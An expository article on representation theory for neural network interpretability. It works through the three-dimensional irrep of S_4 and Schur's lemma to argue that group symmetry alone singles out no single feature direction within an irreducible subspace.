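# Why an irreducible subspace has no privileged basis for one-dimensional features

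## Groups acting on activations, and what makes a basis privileged

An irreducible subspace is a subspace that a group of symmetries maps into itself and that contains no smaller subspace with the same property, apart from the zero vector alone. The idea comes from representation theory, which studies symmetries by representing them as matrices. It applies to neural networks because a layer's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input, form a vector, and a symmetry of the task can act on such vectors through matrices. Interpretability researchers usually look for features that lie along single directions in this vector space, but when an irreducible subspace has three or four dimensions, the group preserves the subspace as a whole and no single direction within it.

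### Groups, representations and irreducible subspaces

A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse that undoes each member, and the result of carrying out any two members in turn. The permutations of four objects form a group called S_4, which has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 members. The notation (12) stands for the permutation that swaps objects 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 alone.

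A representation is a rule ρ that assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g, with ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so composing two symmetries corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (In interpretability papers, "representation" often also means a layer's activations, but here it has only its mathematical sense.) For example, S_4 has a representation on R^4, the space of lists of four numbers, in which each permutation rearranges the four entries. Each permutation's matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and 0 elsewhere.

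An invariant subspace is a subspace that every ρ(g) maps into itself. In R^4, the multiples of (1,1,1,1) form an invariant line, since rearranging equal entries changes nothing. The vectors whose entries sum to zero form a three-dimensional invariant subspace, since rearranging the entries preserves their sum. Every vector in R^4 is the sum of a vector from each subspace, with its mean repeated four times in the first and its deviations from the mean in the second.

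A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if its only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. The lecture notes *Introduction to representation theory* (Etingof, Golberg and colleagues, 2009) give this definition and prove Maschke's theorem, which implies that every finite-dimensional real or complex representation of a finite group splits into irreps.

One more definition concerns lengths and angles. A representation is orthogonal if every ρ(g) preserves them, which in matrix terms means ρ(g)ᵀρ(g) = I. Permutation matrices pass this test. Other representations of a finite group may fail it in the coordinates one happens to have, but an averaging trick repairs them. Take any inner product B and define a new one by

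⟨v, w⟩ = (1/|G|) Σ_g B(ρ(g)v, ρ(g)w),

where |G| is the number of group elements. Replacing v and w by ρ(h)v and ρ(h)w only reorders the sum, so the group preserves the new inner product. Etingof and colleagues prove the complex version of this and add that on an irrep the invariant inner product is unique up to a positive factor, which also holds over the real numbers. The group therefore settles what "length" and "right angle" mean inside an irrep, up to one overall scale. That is a good deal of geometry, but it still leaves infinitely many orthonormal bases to choose from once the dimension exceeds one.

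### Four objects and a three-dimensional irrep

Let V be the three-dimensional space of vectors in R^4 whose entries sum to zero. To see that V is irreducible, suppose that an invariant subspace W of V contains a nonzero vector v. The entries of v sum to zero without all being zero, so two of them differ, say v_i ≠ v_j. Swapping those two entries and subtracting the result from v gives (v_i − v_j)(e_i − e_j), where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. So W contains e_i − e_j, and because W is invariant, it also contains e_k − e_l for every other pair. These differences span V, so W is all of V.

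Etingof and colleagues describe the same irrep both as the zero-sum functions on four elements and as the symmetries of a regular tetrahedron, including reflections, with S_4 permuting the four corners.

A convenient orthonormal basis of V is

u1 = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2
u2 = (1, 1, −2, 0)/√6
u3 = (1, 1, 1, −3)/√12

The swap (12) negates u1 and leaves u2 and u3 unchanged, because u2 and u3 each have equal entries in the first two positions. Its matrix in this basis is diag(−1, 1, 1).

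The swap (34) fixes u1, which has zeros in positions 3 and 4, and turns u2 into (1, 1, 0, −2)/√6. To read off the coordinates of this vector, take inner products: with u2 the result is 2/6 = 1/3, and with u3 it is 8/√72 = 2√2/3. Likewise u3 becomes (1, 1, −3, 1)/√12, with coordinates 2√2/3 along u2 and −1/3 along u3. On the plane of u2 and u3 the swap therefore acts by

[[1/3, 2√2/3], [2√2/3, −1/3]].

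In this basis, (12) flips the sign of one coordinate and (34) mixes two, although each simply swaps two objects. The difference comes entirely from the basis, whose first vector compares objects 1 and 2. If we relabel the objects so that the basis starts from (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, (12) gets the matrix that (34) had, and (34) gets the matrix that (12) had.

### When a symmetry acts on a network's activations

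A permutation of objects acts, in the first place, on the inputs of a task. Whether it also acts on activations is a question about the network. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, state the condition. Let w be a state of the world and f(w) the activation vector that the network ends up with. The symmetry g acts on activations if there is a transformation of activation space such that

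g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every w and every g.

In words, transforming the world and then running the network gives the same vector as running the network and then transforming its activations. Higgins and colleagues stress that such a transformation of activations is not guaranteed to exist. If two states of the world produce the same activation vector, but g turns them into states that produce different vectors, then no transformation of activations can meet this condition, because it would have to map one vector to two different vectors.

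Even where an action exists, it may not be linear. Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers, on pictures of an object that moves around a grid, re-enters at the opposite edge when it leaves, and cycles through colours in steps. The learned numbers tracked position and colour quite well. But a step to the right added a constant to one of them, which is a translation rather than a matrix multiplication, and the network did not preserve the wrap-around at the edges. Representation theory applies only when the transformation is a matrix, at least to a good approximation, so that f(g·w) = ρ(g)f(w), and one has to check this for each trained network.

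A layer that receives a score for each of four objects and subtracts the mean from each score satisfies the condition exactly. Scores of (5, 1, 1, 1) give the activation vector (3, −1, −1, −1). Swapping the first two objects changes the scores to (1, 5, 1, 1) and the activation vector to (−1, 3, −1, −1), which is the old vector with its first two entries swapped. The layer's activations fill V, and S_4 acts on them by the irrep above.

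A one-dimensional feature in such a layer is a property of the input that the network encodes as a coordinate along one direction of activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) builds its account of networks on this picture, in which each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The paper also remarks that features seem identifiable, in that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures.

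In V that distinction becomes hard to draw. For scores x1 to x4, the coordinate along u1 is (x1 − x2)/√2, which measures how much object 1 outscores object 2, so u1 looks like a feature. The direction (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 compares objects 1 and 3 in the same way, but in the chosen basis it is the mixture ½u1 + (√3/2)u2. An analyst who had started from objects 1 and 3 would call that direction the feature and u1 the mixture, and the symmetry of the task gives no reason to prefer either description.

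The sign representation of S_4, by contrast, is one-dimensional. Every permutation is a product of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The sign representation assigns the 1×1 matrix +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. (The determinants of the matrices on V give the same values: (12) and (34) both have determinant −1, and their product, an even permutation, has determinant +1.) If a network that takes permutations as input stores parity along a direction p, then ρ(g)p is p or −p for every g, so the whole group preserves the line through p. An analyst can rescale or reverse p but can't choose a different line. A single direction is therefore a natural feature in this case, and its coordinate represents whether the permutation is even or odd.

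The example works only if the sign representation occurs exactly once in the activation space. If it occurs twice, the two copies span a plane on which every permutation acts as multiplication by +1 or −1. Every line in that plane is invariant, so the group action no longer determines a particular line.

S_4 has five irreps over the complex numbers, of dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and all five can be written with real matrices. The one-dimensional irreps are the trivial representation, in which every permutation acts as 1, and the sign representation. Anything else about S_4 that a network might encode linearly needs a two- or three-dimensional subspace.

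### Three sources of a privileged basis

A basis is privileged if something other than the analyst's choice singles it out. The term comes from work on network architecture. Elhage and colleagues explain it by contrast with word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the embeddings have different coordinates. No individual coordinate of an embedding is therefore special. If part of the architecture treats the coordinates separately, we can no longer change the basis freely, and the basis is privileged.

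Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, adopted the term and made the same point with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If its inner activations are rotated by O, changing the next layer's weights to W₂O⁻¹ keeps the output the same, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, later widened the term to cover any property of a model that makes some directions stand out, and listed initialisation, normalisation, regularisation and the optimiser as possible sources alongside the activation function.

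At least three things can privilege a direction: the symmetry group, the data distribution, and the architecture together with its training procedure. The claim that an irreducible subspace has no privileged basis for one-dimensional features concerns only the group. It means that the matrices ρ(g) alone don't single out any direction in the subspace as a feature. A finite group may still permute a small set of directions among themselves, but the claim covers only individual directions, so such sets need separate treatment.

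Higgins and colleagues reached a related view. Their definition of a disentangled representation requires a separate subspace for each symmetry, but leaves open the dimension of each subspace and the basis inside it. They give rotations in three dimensions as an example of a group that resists this separation. Rotations about the x, y and z axes do not commute, and the group does not factor into three independent parts, so one subspace has to represent them all. Their argument is about splitting the group, whereas irreducibility is about splitting the space, but in both cases the unit determined by the symmetry can be a subspace of several dimensions.

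The data can single out directions that the group does not. An isotropic Gaussian cloud of points looks the same in every orthonormal basis, but most data are not isotropic. In the layer that subtracts the mean, if the scores of objects 3 and 4 hardly vary while those of objects 1 and 2 move in opposite directions, the activations stretch out along u1. This makes u1 special, although the layer treats all four objects alike. Sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, can also matter. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

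A network's architecture often privileges the coordinate axes, most obviously when a layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of a non-linear network, further training of the later layers could not undo the rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which introduces a rotation-sensitive measure of similarity, reports that copies of the image classifier ResNet20 trained from different random starting points resemble each other more in their own coordinates than after a rotation. However, Brown and colleagues found that even wide networks trained from different starting points do not converge to the same basis.

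Training can privilege a basis even when nothing in the architecture does. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, ought to have no privileged basis, by much the same argument as for word embeddings. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They measured this effect by kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

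Replacing the model's normalisation step with one that treats all orthonormal bases alike did not remove the effect. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed just as well as the original, and their residual streams had no extreme coordinates, so those coordinates were not necessary for performance. The remaining candidate was the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, though the paper did not treat the question as settled. A network can thus favour particular axes even when its task and architecture give it no reason to, so finding such axes inside an irreducible subspace would not show that the group was responsible for them.

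## Why no single axis is closed under the group

If the group is responsible for an axis, the coordinate along it should behave predictably when a symmetry acts. The parity coordinate of S_4 does, since each permutation either keeps its value or reverses its sign. In an irreducible subspace of two or more dimensions, no coordinate behaves like this, and the argument has three steps:

1. A one-dimensional feature that is native to the symmetry is closed, meaning that its value after g acts depends only on g and on its value before.
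2. If a linear coordinate is closed, its multiples form an invariant line in the dual space, which is the space of all linear coordinates on the subspace.
3. The dual of an irrep is itself irreducible, so in two or more dimensions it contains no invariant line.

The other two statements are theorems, but the closure requirement is a proposal about what should count as a feature and is open to dispute.

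Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, gave an early machine-learning version of the argument. When a symmetry acts by a matrix, each new coordinate can depend on all the old ones, so they conclude that it makes no sense to treat the coordinates as separate quantities. But invariant subspaces stay distinct under every symmetry, and splitting them until none can be split further gives the irreps. They use the name "Weyl's principle" for the claim that irreps are the elementary components of a system.

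### From a closed coordinate to an invariant line

Let U be an irreducible representation of dimension d. A linear coordinate on U is a function f that assigns a number to each vector and respects sums and multiples. With an inner product, it has the form f(v) = ⟨a, v⟩ for some vector a. The linear coordinates form the dual space U*, which also has dimension d, and the group acts on them by

(ρ*(g)f)(v) = f(ρ(g⁻¹)v).

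The inverse is there so that ρ*(gh) = ρ*(g)ρ*(h).

Suppose that f is closed and not zero everywhere. Then for each g there is a rule F_g, which could be any function from numbers to numbers, with f(ρ(g)v) = F_g(f(v)) for every v. The zero vector has coordinate 0 and stays where it is, so F_g(0) = 0. Hence every vector with coordinate 0 still has coordinate 0 after g acts. Now choose a vector v₀ with f(v₀) = 1. For any v, the vector v − f(v)v₀ has coordinate 0, and applying g to it gives

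f(ρ(g)v) = f(v) · f(ρ(g)v₀).

So F_g multiplies by the number f(ρ(g)v₀). Every symmetry therefore turns f into a multiple of itself, and the multiples of f form an invariant line in U*.

To see that U* has no invariant line when d > 1, suppose L is an invariant subspace of U* other than zero and U* itself. Let K be the set of vectors in U on which every coordinate in L is 0. Its dimension is d − dim L, so K is neither zero nor all of U. K is also invariant, because for any v in K, f in L and g in the group, f(ρ(g)v) = (ρ*(g⁻¹)f)(v), which is 0 since ρ*(g⁻¹)f is also in L. But U is irreducible, so it has no such subspace, and L can't exist. When d = 1, as with parity, the only line is U* itself, so the argument doesn't apply.

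If the representation is orthogonal, f(ρ(g)v) = ⟨ρ(g⁻¹)a, v⟩, so a closed coordinate would make the line through a invariant in U itself, and the argument does not need the dual space. Without orthogonality, an axis can be invariant when its coordinate is not closed, and the reverse can also happen. For example, the matrices [[1, t], [0, 1]], for real t, send (x, y) to (x + ty, y). They preserve the line y = 0, but the x-coordinate is not closed because its new value depends on y. The y-coordinate is closed, although the line x = 0 is not invariant. Cohen and Welling avoid this complication by treating a subspace and its orthogonal complement as separate parts only if both are invariant.

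The proof assumes that the rule F_g works for every vector in U. On a finite set of activations, closure can hold simply because each activation has a different coordinate value. Suppose that four objects always have the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The combination x1 + 10x2 + 100x3 + 1000x4 then has 24 different values, one for each order, so a lookup table can give the new value for every old value and every permutation. Subtracting the mean shifts all 24 values by the same amount, so they stay different. The proof rules out such a coordinate once the scores can vary freely. It also holds on a finite set of activations if they span U and F_g must be multiplication by a number, because that rule then extends to all of U.

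The argument also covers only linear coordinates. In an orthogonal irrep, every symmetry preserves the length |v|, so this single number is closed under the group, but it is not a coordinate along any direction.

### The test on four objects

In the three-dimensional irrep V of S_4, write c1, c2 and c3 for the coordinates along u1, u2 and u3. In terms of scores, c2 = (x1 + x2 − 2x3)/√6, which compares object 3 with objects 1 and 2. After the swap (34), its value is

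(1/3)c2 + (2√2/3)c3,

which is the old value of (x1 + x2 − 2x4)/√6. This depends on the score of object 4, which did not enter c2 at all. The activation vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −3) both have c2 = 0. The swap leaves the first unchanged, with c2 still 0, and turns the second into (1, 1, −3, 1), with c2 = 8/√6, or about 3.27. Knowing c2 and the permutation is therefore not enough to work out the new c2.

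An axis can be closed under some permutations in S_4 but not others. The coordinate c1 = (x1 − x2)/√2 changes sign under (12) and stays the same under (34), so it is closed under the group of four permutations that these two swaps generate. It is not closed under (13), which turns it into (x3 − x2)/√2. Under the group of four, V splits into three invariant lines, through (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). An analyst who tried only those four permutations would find three closed coordinates and could mistake them for features closed under all of S_4.

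The correlation between a coordinate's values before and after g acts measures how close the coordinate is to being closed. If the irrep is orthogonal and the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable in all directions, this correlation is ⟨a, ρ(g)a⟩ for the coordinate along a unit vector a. For u2 and (34) it is 1/3, so the old value accounts for one-ninth of the variance of the new one.

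For a unit vector a, the share of ρ(g)a's squared length that lies along a is ⟨a, ρ(g)a⟩², and its average over the whole group is 1/d for every axis. To prove this, let M be the average of ρ(g)aaᵀρ(g)ᵀ over all g. M is symmetric and commutes with every ρ(h), so its eigenspaces are invariant. Because the representation is irreducible, M has only one eigenvalue. Its trace is 1, so M = I/d, and the average of ⟨a, ρ(g)a⟩² is aᵀMa = 1/d. In V, where d = 3, the average share is one-third for every axis, so no axis is closer to being closed by this measure.

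### The orbit of one vector spans the space

One can keep the axis and add the other coordinates needed to predict its value after a group element acts. Adding c3 is enough to predict c2 under the swap (34), but covering the whole group requires adding coordinates until they span the entire irreducible subspace.

The orbit of any nonzero vector a in U, the set of all ρ(g)a, spans U. Applying ρ(h) to ρ(g)a gives ρ(hg)a, which is also in the orbit, so the span of the orbit is an invariant subspace. This subspace contains a, so it is not zero, and because U is irreducible, it must be all of U. Conversely, if every nonzero vector in U has an orbit that spans U, then the only invariant subspaces of U are zero and U itself. Etingof and colleagues set the general version of this equivalence as an exercise.

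If the group maps a set of feature directions into itself, and the set contains one axis of an irrep, the set must therefore span the whole irrep. In V, the orbit of u1 consists of the 12 vectors (e_i − e_j)/√2, which lie on six lines. The orbit of u2 also has 12 vectors, each on its own line, and the orbit of u3 has four vectors. Each orbit spans all three dimensions of V.

The orbit can span even more dimensions if the activation space contains the same irrep several times. *From Characters to Matrices* (2026), which constructs irreps from the orbits of well-chosen vectors, gives an example for S_4 using the regular representation, a 24-dimensional space with one basis vector for each permutation. The two-dimensional irrep occurs twice in this space, occupying four dimensions, and the orbit of the identity's basis vector, projected onto those dimensions, spans all four. The paper instead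 starts from a mixture of three basis vectors and adjusts it step by step until the orbit spans a single two-dimensional copy. A direction found in a network may likewise mix several copies, so that any subspace that contains it and is closed under the group has more than d dimensions.

### What a single axis can distinguish

Although one coordinate is not closed, it still carries some information about which permutation has acted. Take v = e4 − (1,1,1,1)/4, which lies on the same line as u3 but points the other way. A permutation g moves it to e_{g(4)} − (1,1,1,1)/4, where g(4) is the object to which g sends object 4. Since |v|² = 3/4, the normalised coefficient

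⟨v, ρ(g)v⟩/|v|²

is 1 for the 6 permutations that fix object 4 and −1/3 for the other 18.

The 6 permutations form a subgroup, the stabiliser of v. Measuring along ρ(h)v instead picks out the 6 permutations that send 4 to h(4), which form a coset of that subgroup: the set obtained by multiplying all its members by h. The largest value of such a coefficient thus identifies a coset and not a single element. (Some neurons in trained networks respond to cosets in a similar way.)

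The coefficient also shows why closure fails. A value of −1/3 means that object 4 has gone to 1, 2 or 3, but does not determine which. If (34) acts next, the value rises to 1 if object 4 had gone to 3, and stays at −1/3 if it had gone to 1 or 2.

In an orthonormal basis, each diagonal entry of ρ(g) is the coefficient of an axis's image along that same axis. The sum of these entries, the trace, is the same in every basis. On R^4, the trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects it fixes. The invariant line through (1,1,1,1) contributes 1, so the trace on V is the number of fixed objects minus one. *Representation theory of finite groups through (basic) algebraic geometry* (2020) uses this number, for permutations of any number of objects, to weight each permutation in its formula for projecting onto this irrep.

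| Permutations | How many | Trace on V | Trace divided by 3 | Coefficient along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One swap | 6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 for three, −1/3 for three |
| Two separate swaps | 3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Cycle of three objects | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 for two, −1/3 for six |
| Cycle of all four | 6 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The trace on V is largest only at the identity element, because V is faithful, which means that different elements get different matrices. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) prove in *A Toy Model of Universality* that for finite groups, the trace of ρ(g) is at most d, and it equals d only if ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Repeating g enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a root of unity, and d roots of unity can add up to d only if they are all 1. If a representation is not faithful, other elements can also get the identity matrix.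 For example, the two-dimensional irrep of S_4 assigns it to the identity element and to the three permutations made of two separate swaps, so its trace is largest at all four elements.

Chughtai and colleagues report that small networks trained to multiply group elements score each candidate answer c for the product ab by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), or by a weighted sum of such traces from several irreps. With V, the correct answer would score 3 and every other candidate at most 1. If a network used only the coefficient along v, six candidates would tie for the top score. The trace avoids this tie because it uses every entry of ρ(ab). It is the sum of ρ(ab)_ij ρ(c⁻¹)_ji over all i and j, which has nine products in V.

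A less symmetric axis than v can distinguish the identity from every other permutation. The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has four different entries, so only the identity leaves it unchanged, and its normalised coefficient is 1 only for the identity. But the next-highest coefficient is 0.8, whereas the normalised trace is at most 1/3 for every permutation other than the identity. The coefficient also differs between permutations that differ only in how the objects are labelled. It is 0.8 for (12) and −0.8 for (14), while the trace is the same for all six swaps.

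### Is closure the right requirement?

The closure argument requires only irreducibility. It works for real and complex representations of finite and infinite groups, as long as the space has finite dimension. It does not use Schur's lemma or depend on how the data are distributed. Anyone who rejects its conclusion for an irreducible subspace has to reject the requirement that a feature be closed.

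The main reason to require closure is that closed features can be tracked separately. Higgins and colleagues point out that an agent could learn much more efficiently how its world changes if each change acted linearly on its own part of the activation space, and that it could ignore the parts irrelevant to a later task. Their definition in effect requires subspaces to be closed, but not individual axes. For an object moving on a grid, they allow the axes of the position subspace to be any rotation of the horizontal and vertical directions.

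However, a property can be useful without being closed. Whether object 1 outscores object 2 is well defined for any input, and the next layer can compute it from c1 alone. Because c1 is not closed, the only thing we lose is the ability to predict its value after every permutation from its old value alone. Similarly, when someone turns a book over, the new height of a corner depends on more than its old height, but height still affects how far the book would fall if dropped. The vertical direction is special here because of gravity, not because of the rotations. Higgins and colleagues make the related suggestion that an agent could use gravity to separate vertical movements from horizontal ones.

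In *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, Cohen and Welling (2014) present a choice between statistically independent factors and irreps as the elementary parts of a representation. They favour irreps, and treat independence and decorrelation as proxies for the deeper goal of irreducibility. Someone who starts from independence can reject the closure requirement, because independent features can lie along separate axes of a single irreducible subspace.

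One can also keep the symmetry-based view but require only that each symmetry map a feature's line to the line of some feature in the same set. The four lines in the orbit of u3 satisfy this condition, though none is invariant.

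## What Schur's lemma rules out

The closure argument applies only if features are required to be closed. Schur's lemma, which Issai Schur published in 1905, applies however features are defined, because it concerns linear maps. It describes every linear map that commutes with the action of a group on an irrep. There are so few of these maps that no method based on the group action alone can return an axis.

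A linear map T is equivariant if Tρ(g) = ρ(g)T for every g, meaning that applying a symmetry before T gives the same result as applying it after. Subtracting the mean from four scores is equivariant under S_4, but keeping only the difference between the scores of objects 1 and 2 is not, because a permutation applied first can put other objects in those two positions. If T maps one representation to another, the condition becomes Tρ(g) = ρ′(g)T, where ρ′ is the representation on the target space.

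### The lemma and its proof

Let U and U′ be irreps of the same group, and let T be an equivariant map from U to U′. Schur's lemma has two parts:

1. T is either zero or invertible.
2. If U′ = U and the vector space is complex, then T = λI for some number λ.

To prove part 1, we start with the vectors that T sends to zero. If Tv = 0, then Tρ(g)v = ρ′(g)Tv = 0, so these vectors form an invariant subspace of U, which must be zero or all of U. The vectors of the form Tv also form an invariant subspace of U′, because ρ′(g)Tv = T(ρ(g)v), and it must be zero or all of U′. If T is not zero, it therefore sends only the zero vector to zero and reaches every vector in U′, so it is invertible.

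Part 2 uses the fact that every complex square matrix has an eigenvalue λ, a root of its characteristic polynomial. The map T − λI is also equivariant, and it sends an eigenvector of T to zero, so it is not invertible. By part 1 it must be zero, so T = λI.

Activations are real numbers, however, and a real matrix can lack real eigenvalues, as a 90-degree rotation of the plane does. So *An Elementary Introduction to Groups and Representations* states part 1 for real and complex representations but part 2 only for complex ones. This problem doesn't arise in odd dimensions, because a real polynomial of odd degree always has a real root. T = λI therefore holds in every real irrep of odd dimension, including the three-dimensional irrep V of S_4.

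### Real, complex and quaternionic type

The commutant of an irrep is the set of all equivariant maps from the irrep to itself. Sums and products of these maps are equivariant, and by part 1 every nonzero one has an inverse, which is also equivariant. Frobenius proved in 1877 that any finite-dimensional system with these properties over the real numbers is a copy of the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions. *Universality of single qudit gates* (2016), a paper on quantum computing, states this result as the version of Schur's lemma for real irreps. An irrep is of real, complex or quaternionic type depending on which of the three its commutant is a copy of.

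V is of real type. Its odd dimension implies this, but the following proof also covers the zero-sum irreps of S_5 and all larger permutation groups. The swap (12) reverses e_1 − e_2 and leaves every vector perpendicular to it unchanged. If a linear map T commutes with every permutation, it must send e_1 − e_2 to a vector that the swap also reverses, so T(e_1 − e_2) is a multiple of e_1 − e_2. The same holds for every other pair of objects. Since (e_1 − e_2) + (e_2 − e_3) = e_1 − e_3, the scalar factors for these three pairs are equal, and comparing other pairs in the same way shows that all pairs share one factor λ. The differences span the space, so T = λI.

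This result has a practical use in the design of layers. Sverdlov, Springer and Dym (2024), in *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance Through the Lens of Irreducible Representations*, use it to work out which linear layers are equivariant under permutations. The constant lists and the zero-sum vectors in R^n are different irreps of S_n, so no nonzero equivariant map leads from one to the other, and on each of them the layer acts as a scalar. It must have the form

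Tx = a·x̄·**1** + b(x − x̄·**1**),

where x̄ is the mean of x and **1** is a list of ones. For four objects, equivariance leaves 2 free numbers out of the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix. Such a layer multiplies every comparison between objects by the same b, so it can't amplify the comparison of objects 1 and 2 more than that of objects 1 and 3.

Rotations of the plane are of complex type. If J is the quarter-turn, the matrices that commute with all rotations are those of the form aI + bJ, which add and multiply like the complex numbers a + bi. (The next section works out what this means for sine and cosine.)

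The smallest example of quaternionic type has four dimensions. The quaternions are the numbers a + bi + cj + dk, with i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k and ji = −k. The eight quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k form the quaternion group, which acts by left multiplication on the space of all quaternions, R^4. For any nonzero quaternion v, the vectors v, iv, jv and kv are perpendicular and equally long, so the orbit of v spans R^4 and the representation is irreducible.

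Suppose T commutes with left multiplication by i, j and k. By linearity it commutes with left multiplication by every quaternion q, so T(q) = T(q·1) = qT(1). T is therefore right multiplication by T(1), which can be any quaternion. *Lie groups and Lie algebras* (2022) uses the same example, with left and right exchanged and all quaternions of length 1 as the group, to show that part 2 of the lemma fails over the real numbers.

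The type of an irrep can be found by averaging (tr ρ(g))² over the group, which gives 1 for real type, 2 for complex type and 4 for quaternionic type. This average is the dimension of the commutant. Averaging ρ(g)Aρ(g)⁻¹ over all g turns any matrix A into one that commutes with the group and leaves A unchanged if it already commutes, so the averaging is a projection onto the commutant. The trace of a projection is the dimension of its image, and in an orthogonal representation the map A ↦ ρ(g)Aρ(g)⁻¹ has trace (tr ρ(g))². For V, the table of traces in the previous section gives (9 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 6)/24 = 1, so V has real type.

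| Type | Example | Dimension | Matrices that commute with the group | Average squared trace | Dimension of the span of all ρ(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | S_4 on V | 3 | λI | 1 | 9 |
| Complex | Rotations of the plane | 2 | aI + bJ | 2 | 2 |
| Quaternionic | Quaternion group on R^4 | 4 | Right multiplication by a quaternion | 4 | 4 |

*A diameter gap for quotients of the unit sphere* (2019) relates the three types to complex representations. An irrep of real type stays irreducible when its vectors are allowed complex coordinates. An irrep of complex or quaternionic type is a complex irrep of half the dimension, with each complex coordinate treated as two real ones. Every irrep of a permutation group S_n is of real type because, as Sverdlov and colleagues explain, a classical result shows that all complex irreps of S_n can be written with rational matrices. So for tasks whose symmetries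 are all the permutations of some objects, the commutant of an irrep contains only scalars.

### No equivariant projection onto an axis

A projection is a linear map P with P² = P, such as the map that keeps a vector's component along one axis and discards the rest. If P is an equivariant map from an irrep to itself, then P is zero or invertible by part 1 of the lemma. If P is invertible, multiplying both sides of P² = P by P⁻¹ gives P = I. So the only equivariant projections are zero and the identity. This holds for all three types because the argument does not use part 2.

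Any rule that computes a projection P from the unlabelled set of matrices ρ(g) must return an equivariant projection if its result does not depend on the coordinates. Coordinate independence means that if every ρ(g) changes to Qρ(g)Q⁻¹, then P changes to QPQ⁻¹. Let Q be ρ(h) for some group element h. Since ρ(h)ρ(g)ρ(h)⁻¹ = ρ(hgh⁻¹), this change only reorders the set, so the rule must return the same P. Hence ρ(h)Pρ(h)⁻¹ = P for every h, which makes P equivariant, and by Schur's lemma the rule can't return a single axis.

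If each matrix is labelled with its group element, a rule can pick out an axis. For example, "the direction that (12) reverses" defines the line through u1. But S_4 has six swaps, and each reverses its own direction, so choosing u1 this way depends on choosing (12) over the other five.

The condition that only scalars commute with a group neither implies nor follows from the condition that the group preserves no line. Rotations of the plane preserve no line, but every matrix aI + bJ commutes with them. The invertible upper triangular 2×2 matrices preserve the line y = 0, although only scalars commute with all of them. In an orthogonal representation of two or more dimensions, the first condition does imply the second, because the perpendicular projection onto an invariant line would commute with the group and is not a scalar.

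Schur's lemma covers only linear maps. Squaring the four entries of a vector in V and then subtracting the mean of the squares is equivariant under S_4, but it is not a multiple of the identity. It sends (3, −1, −1, −1) to (6, −2, −2, −2), which is twice the original vector, and (1, −1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, −½, −½), which points in a new direction. A non-linear equivariant layer can therefore affect the line through (3, −1, −1, −1) differently from the line through (1, −1, 0, 0). But equivariance makes it act the same way on all four lines in the orbit of the line through (3, −1, −1, −1), so it does not single out one of them.

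### Invariant data vary equally in every direction

An analyst might hope to find an axis from the statistics of the activations instead. Let x be a random activation vector in an orthogonal irrep U of dimension d, and suppose that its distribution is invariant, meaning that ρ(g)x has the same distribution as x for every g. Then the second-moment matrix of x is

E[xxᵀ] = (E|x|²/d)·I.

To prove this, let S = E[xxᵀ]. Invariance gives ρ(g)Sρ(g)ᵀ = S, and since ρ(g)ᵀ = ρ(g)⁻¹, S commutes with every ρ(g). Its eigenspaces are therefore invariant, as in the proof that every axis has an average share of 1/d. Since S is also symmetric, irreducibility implies that it has only one eigenvalue λ, so S = λI. The trace of S is both E|x|² and dλ, so λ = E|x|²/d.

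The proof works for all three types because a symmetric matrix always has a real eigenvalue, while a general matrix may not. If d > 1, the mean of x is also zero, since a nonzero mean would span an invariant line. The coordinate along every unit vector then has the same variance, E|x|²/d, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, cannot single out any direction.

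The layer that subtracts the mean from four scores is an example. Suppose the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the 5 is equally likely to belong to any of the four objects. The activation vector is then (3, −1, −1, −1) or one of its rearrangements, with squared length 12, so the variance should be 12/3 = 4 in every direction. Along u1, the coordinate is 2√2, −2√2, 0 and 0 in the four cases, so the mean square is (8 + 8)/4 = 4. Along u3, it is 2/√3 in three cases and −√12 in the fourth, so the mean square is again (4/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 + 12)/4 = 4.

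The two distributions still differ in shape, with a kurtosis of 2 along u1 and 7/3 along u3. Invariance makes the second moments equal in all directions, but the fourth moments can differ. A method that uses higher moments can therefore distinguish some axes from others, although it gives the same value for every axis in an orbit.

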